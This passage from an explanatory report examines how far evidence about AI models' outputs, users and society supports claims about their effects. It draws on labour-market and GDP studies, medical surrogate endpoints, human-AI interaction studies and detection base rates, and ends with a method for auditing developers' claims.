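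Estimates of output raise the same question about the counterfactual. In 2025, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. This share probably overstates how much growth would have been lost without the AI boom. Furman noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without it, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference (Fortune, 2025).

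Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the counterfactual with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. The simulation compares actual spending on data centres and their equipment with the 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending was worth 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but about three quarters of it went on imports, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The extra spending and the accompanying rise in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

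These are effects of building data centres and of investors' enthusiasm. The simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, so its 0.3% figure would be the same even if the finished data centres stood idle. AI can also create jobs in one way while destroying them in another, so a study of young office workers and a study of the building boom could report opposite effects on employment and both be right.

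Furman sees signs that AI use has raised productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Output per hour can also rise when strong demand leads firms to work their staff and machines harder. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent technology boom disappears once the data are adjusted for this.

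### Delay, attribution to one model, and access to data

Evidence about effects on society comes long after the decisions it could have informed. Humlum and Vestergaard published their latest results in March 2026, 15 months after their records end. By then, employers had newer models that could do much more of a task without help.

None of these studies can show that a particular model caused a change. The payroll study combines GPT-4's ratings of tasks with records of Claude's use, and the employers in it may have used either of those models or others, so its result concerns AI in general. OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it to work out how many jobs their own products have affected, or whether withdrawing one would help, since customers could switch to a competitor. To isolate one model's effect, researchers would need places or periods in which both that model and its close substitutes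 were unavailable.

Companies also hold much of the data. ADP's records are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the full analysis, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly results by occupation and offer their code on request. ADP supports their research centre financially and may review the paper to protect confidential information. These ties are a reason to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence that ADP influenced the findings.

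The more serious problem is that the researchers couldn't find out which firms used AI, because ADP had made the firms in its records anonymous. They compared states instead, and found the steepest decline among exposed young workers where people used Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

Public records can fill some of these gaps. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. Claims can reveal layoffs quickly, but they will mostly miss graduates who were never hired, and reduced hiring drives the gap in the payroll data. National accounts are also incomplete, since they have no separate line for AI investment, as Federal Reserve economists quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) point out.

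### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the decline in young people's employment predicts something different, and more than one may be partly right.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI does beginners' work | Firms hire fewer beginners after they adopt AI, especially for tasks that it can do alone |
| Higher interest rates | Hiring recovers some time after rates fall, most clearly in firms that rely on borrowing |
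| End of the pandemic boom | Employment settles near its earlier trend |
| Tax rules | The decline is concentrated in firms with high research and software costs |
| Outsourcing | The same firms hire more staff or contractors abroad |
| Disrupted schooling | Later graduates, whose schooling was less disrupted, do better even as AI use grows |

The most useful new data would combine the strengths of the Danish and American studies. They would cover every employer, record each worker's age and occupation monthly, and show when each firm began using AI and for which tasks. Researchers could then compare firms that had been hiring at similar rates before some of them adopted AI. They would also need to track the adopters' competitors, which might lose business to the adopters and cut jobs.

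Even these data would leave some doubt, because firms choose when to adopt AI. A company that expects to shrink may buy AI to save money, and its later job cuts would then look like an effect of the AI. A trial could reduce this doubt by offering free AI tools and training to a large group of small firms, with a randomly chosen half starting a year before the rest. This would show how AI affects hiring at firms like those in the trial. To measure job losses at their competitors as well, researchers would have to randomise whole local markets.

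## Using evidence from one scope to support a claim at another

Evaluators can rarely measure everything a claim covers. A company with only benchmark scores may say that its model helps people, and a company with a good user trial may say that its model benefits society. Either claim may be true, but it depends on an unmeasured link between the company's results and the benefit it claims. Medical researchers have the same problem when they must judge a drug before they know whether it helps patients live longer.

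### Surrogates and the heart-rhythm drugs

A *surrogate* is an early or cheap measure that researchers use to predict an outcome that is slow or costly to observe. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes. According to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome, and correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough.

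Drugs for irregular heartbeats are a well-known example. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial selected patients in whom such a drug suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

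The drugs reduced the number of extra heartbeats, which was the surrogate, but raised the death rate. Extra beats may partly be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case a drug can suppress them without repairing the damage. A drug can also do harm in ways that a count of extra beats doesn't measure.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, ask for evidence at two levels: that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and that, across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

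For a health chatbot, patient-level evidence might show that people who receive correct answers make better decisions. A new version that gives more correct answers still may not improve decisions, because its answers may also be so long that readers miss the main point. Trial-level evidence would come from many pairs of models and would show how much users gain when one model outscores another.

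Suppose past comparisons of this kind fit the equation

predicted gain for users = 0.3 × gain in benchmark score

with a margin of error of four percentage points for a new pair of models. A model that gains 10 points on the benchmark should then improve users' results by three points, but the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of seven. The benchmark gain would have to exceed 4/0.3, or about 13 points, before an evaluator could be confident that users benefit at all. Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

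Even established surrogates often fail this test. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less between treatments' effects on the surrogate and on survival. The evidence for blood pressure is much stronger, with 123 drug trials and 613,815 participants, but it may not apply to a surgical treatment for high blood pressure. Similarly, if researchers established a link between benchmark scores and user benefit by comparing larger models with smaller ones, that link might not hold for a change in how a model phrases its answers.

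### Two early tests of the link

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating people and models together, in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. They collected 1,015 records of people using the models for five tasks, recruiting 189 people for conversation, 342 for multiple-choice questions, 350 for crosswords, 39 for editing summaries and 32 for writing metaphors.

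On the multiple-choice questions, people using TextDavinci got 69% right, compared with 48% to 54% for people using the other models. But a model's own accuracy did not always predict how well people did with it. TextBabbage was the least accurate model on nutrition questions, yet people using it tied for the best results on them. Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority, and each topic had only six questions, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

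The results for summaries conflicted more clearly. Outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the original article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But the people who edited the summaries changed TextBabbage's more, by an average of 16.3 words compared with 12.4, and rated that model less helpful. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which may have kept its summaries accurate without making them good starting points for an editor.

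Users' opinions were also an unreliable guide to performance. Crossword solvers rated TextDavinci the most helpful model, but they got significantly more letters correct with it in only one of the five puzzles, and in another they did worse with it.

Two years later, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar test with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as possible from a pool of 17. A control group worked without a model, and the others had one of seven models, in a chat window or as autocomplete. The table compares the chat models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, with the time people took per task.

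| Comparison | Improvement in benchmark score | Reduction in users' time | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

People generally worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but a much larger improvement in score did not bring a larger gain in speed. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond some point. The data are too imprecise to establish this, because each group had only about 25 to 35 people and the two intervals overlap widely. No model led to a statistically significant increase in the number of tasks people completed.

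Programmers' preferences didn't match their performance here either. They worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the 7b model's. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the 7b model. Some users found the delay annoying, but it did not significantly affect users' results.

### Newer tests, including successful predictions

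In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the link with a larger set of 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In their main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| | GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Models answer alone, in their own words | 25 percentage points |
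| People go straight to the model | 9 points |
| People try the question first, then use the model | 5 points |

GPT-4o did better than Llama both on the output test and when people used the models, but its lead on the test was about three to five times as large as its lead with users. GPT-4o was less accurate in mathematics when people used it, partly because they left out details that the benchmark questions include. People also caught some of Llama's mistakes, which narrowed the gap further.

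In mathematics, people with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone. The effects of people's omissions and corrections may have cancelled out, so another model's accuracy alone might not predict how accurate people would be with it.

The design of the output test strongly affected how closely its scores matched users' accuracy. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer in their own words reduced the difference to 10 points, but the scores still predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly. The correlation between the models' accuracy and users' accuracy was about 0.45, but would have been 0.88 or higher if they had differed only through random variation.

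Some output measures predict users' votes well. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) describes MMLU as strongly correlated with interactive evaluations of text models. But for audio models, it found that no benchmark had a rank correlation above 0.49 with users' preferences. Even a strong correlation with votes doesn't show that people do better with the higher-scoring model.

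Researchers can sometimes improve a weak surrogate by calibrating it. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studied the practice of asking a model to react to two versions of a product in place of real users. On data from the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds headline experiments from a news site, the model's raw reactions recovered only 39% of the effect on people. The method for correcting this uses past experiments that have both kinds of data to learn a function *μ*(*x*, *y*), the average human response among people with characteristics *x* when the model's response is *y*. Then

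estimated effect = average of *μ* for version B − average of *μ* for version A

Calibration closed the gap in the Upworthy data, but it assumes that the model's response captures everything about the change that affects people, and that the relationship between the model's responses and people's stays the same in the new experiment. Persson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check these assumptions for a truly new change without testing it on people.

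None of these results shows how to predict user benefit from output scores in general, and the models in the user studies are now old. With more accurate models, users may have less room to improve on the answers but could lose more accuracy by asking unclear questions, as happened in the Oxford medical trial. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) proposes a way to measure this for each new model by separating how much the model improves people's performance from how skilled each person is at working with AI.

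### From users to society

A proven benefit to users is a surrogate too, if the claim is about society. If a share *u* of the population uses a model, the average change across everyone is

average change = *u* × change for users + (1 − *u*) × change for non-users

Suppose a fifth of a town's residents use a health assistant, and it raises their chance of getting the right care in time by five percentage points. If non-users are unaffected, the average across the town rises by one point. But the assistant may prompt users to book more appointments, making other patients wait longer. A loss of only 1.25 points among non-users would cancel the gain. When applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, losses among other applicants fully offset any gain in users' chances of being hired.

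This link is also harder to validate than the one between outputs and users. Researchers could validate blood pressure as a surrogate measure because they had 123 trials to compare. Evaluators have no comparable set of similar regions that received chatbots at different times, so they usually have to measure the social outcome directly or leave it out of the claim.

### Rare events among hundreds of millions of users

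Large numbers can make evidence at one scope look like evidence at another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy (2025), so this share comes to about 1.2 million people.

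Finding these people automatically is difficult because they are so rare. Imagine a detector with 90% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who show such signs, and 99% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. Per million users, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
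| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are correct, or about 12%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%. A low share of correct alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot display a helpline number, but not if it sends the police to someone's home.

Counting alarms would also put the share of users at risk at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

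true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives 0.15% again. But if the specificity were 98.9% and 1.13% of users were still flagged, the corrected share would be only about 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity would therefore make the estimate about four times too high. OpenAI similarly warns that its own figures could change materially as its methods improve.

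The 1.2 million and 12% figures don't measure ChatGPT's effect on users. The first is the number of people whose messages contain certain signs, and many of them were probably in distress before they used ChatGPT. The second measures how well a hypothetical detector would sort users. Both figures would be the same whether the conversations had made people safer, harmed them or made no difference. Estimating an effect would require a comparison group.

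OpenAI also reports that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad reply, because OpenAI selected the test conversations for being likely to produce failures and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The improvement from 77% to 91% also doesn't show that fewer users came to harm, since the test measured replies.

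### Blaming or clearing a model on the strength of a social trend

People also make the opposite mistake, using a change in society as evidence about one model. Suppose average exam marks in a region fall by three points in the year that a new chatbot arrives, and a tenth of the pupils use it. If the chatbot affected only those pupils, it would have to lower their marks by an average of 30 points to explain the whole fall. Other chatbots, a harder exam or a change in who took the exam are more plausible explanations for most of the fall.

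A steady regional average doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless either. If a tenth of students used it and their marks fell by five points as a result, the average would fall by only half a point. That would be hard to detect if the average normally moves by a point or two each year. Better teaching could also hide the loss.

A trend is more informative when a claim implies a large effect. If a chatbot used by half of all pupils lowered its users' marks by 20 points, the average for all pupils would fall by about ten. A flat average would be good evidence against an effect of that size, unless something else had raised marks by a similar amount.

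To isolate one chatbot's effect, researchers could compare marks between schools that licensed different chatbots, preferably assigned at random. They could also compare marks before and after an update to one chatbot while the others stayed the same. Reading a chatbot's conversations with pupils can show that it gives away answers, which makes harm to learning plausible, but researchers would still need pupils' results to measure the size of any harm.

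### Auditing a published claim

Anyone can check a developer's claim in five steps:

1. Find out what the developer measured, and whether it was a model's outputs, its users or a wider population.
2. Split the claim into separate statements and identify the scope of each.
3. Where the two scopes differ, write down what would have to happen for the measured result to produce the claimed one.
4. Look for evidence of that link. The best evidence shows that changes in the measure predict changes in the outcome, for similar users, tasks and models.
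5. Write the strongest statement that the evidence supports.

An invented release statement reads, "Our new health assistant answers 91% of medical questions correctly, up from 84%. It helps people make safer decisions and eases the pressure on clinics." The technical report describes a test on 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions but no study with users.

| | "Answers 91% of medical questions correctly" | "Helps people make safer decisions" | "Eases the pressure on clinics" |
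|---|---|---|---|
| Scope measured | Outputs | Outputs | Outputs |
| Scope claimed | Outputs | Experience | Society |
| Link required | Exam questions resemble the questions people ask | People give the relevant facts, then understand and follow good advice | Safer decisions lead to fewer visits overall |
| Evidence for the link | None | None | None |
| Wording allowed | "Answered 91% of 1,200 exam questions correctly, up from 84%" | "We have not tested its effect on users' decisions" | No claim about clinics |

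The first statement is only about outputs, but it still needs correcting because it extends a result on exam questions to medical questions in general. The improvement on the exam is well supported, since with 1,200 questions the seven-point difference has a margin of error of less than three points.

Suppose the company also has a randomised trial of the previous version, in which people with the assistant chose the right level of care six percentage points more often than people using their normal sources. The company can report that result for the previous version, but it can't assume that the new version helps more. Under the equation used earlier, a seven-point gain on the exam predicts an extra 2.1 points for users, with a margin of error of plus or minus four points. The company could fairly say, "In a trial, people using our previous version chose the right level of care more often.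 The new version scores higher on exam questions, but we have not yet tested it with users."

Developers could make such audits easier by adopting practices from medical reporting. Under the checklist by Manyara and colleagues, researchers should say in the abstract that their main measure is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They should also give the evidence linking the two, discuss whether the study was large and long enough to detect harms, and describe any plans to measure the outcome itself. Of 109 medical trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that relied on a surrogate, only 37 discussed whether it was valid.

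### When an output test is enough

Requiring user trials before every decision would be wasteful. Liao and Xiao consider cheaper, less realistic methods reasonable in early development, when the aim is to discard weak options and find problems, and in research that makes only modest claims. They think it is irresponsible for an organisation to rely on cheap tests alone when it releases a model widely.

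The consequences of a mistake matter too. A team choosing between two prompts for an internal tool that drafts meeting notes can compare 100 outputs, pick a prompt and switch to the other if colleagues complain. A hospital choosing a tool to advise patients at home risks more serious harm, and may not hear from the patients who were badly advised.

As with simulated users, a harmful answer in an output test can be enough to reject a model, but finding no harmful answers isn't enough to approve it.

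A team that uses output scores to narrow down a long list of models should allow for the weak link between those scores and how well users do. With 20 candidates and money for a small user study, testing the top four is safer than testing only the top scorer. It is also worth including one lower-scoring model that works differently. If its users do as well as the other models' users, the team has learned that its output test is missing something.
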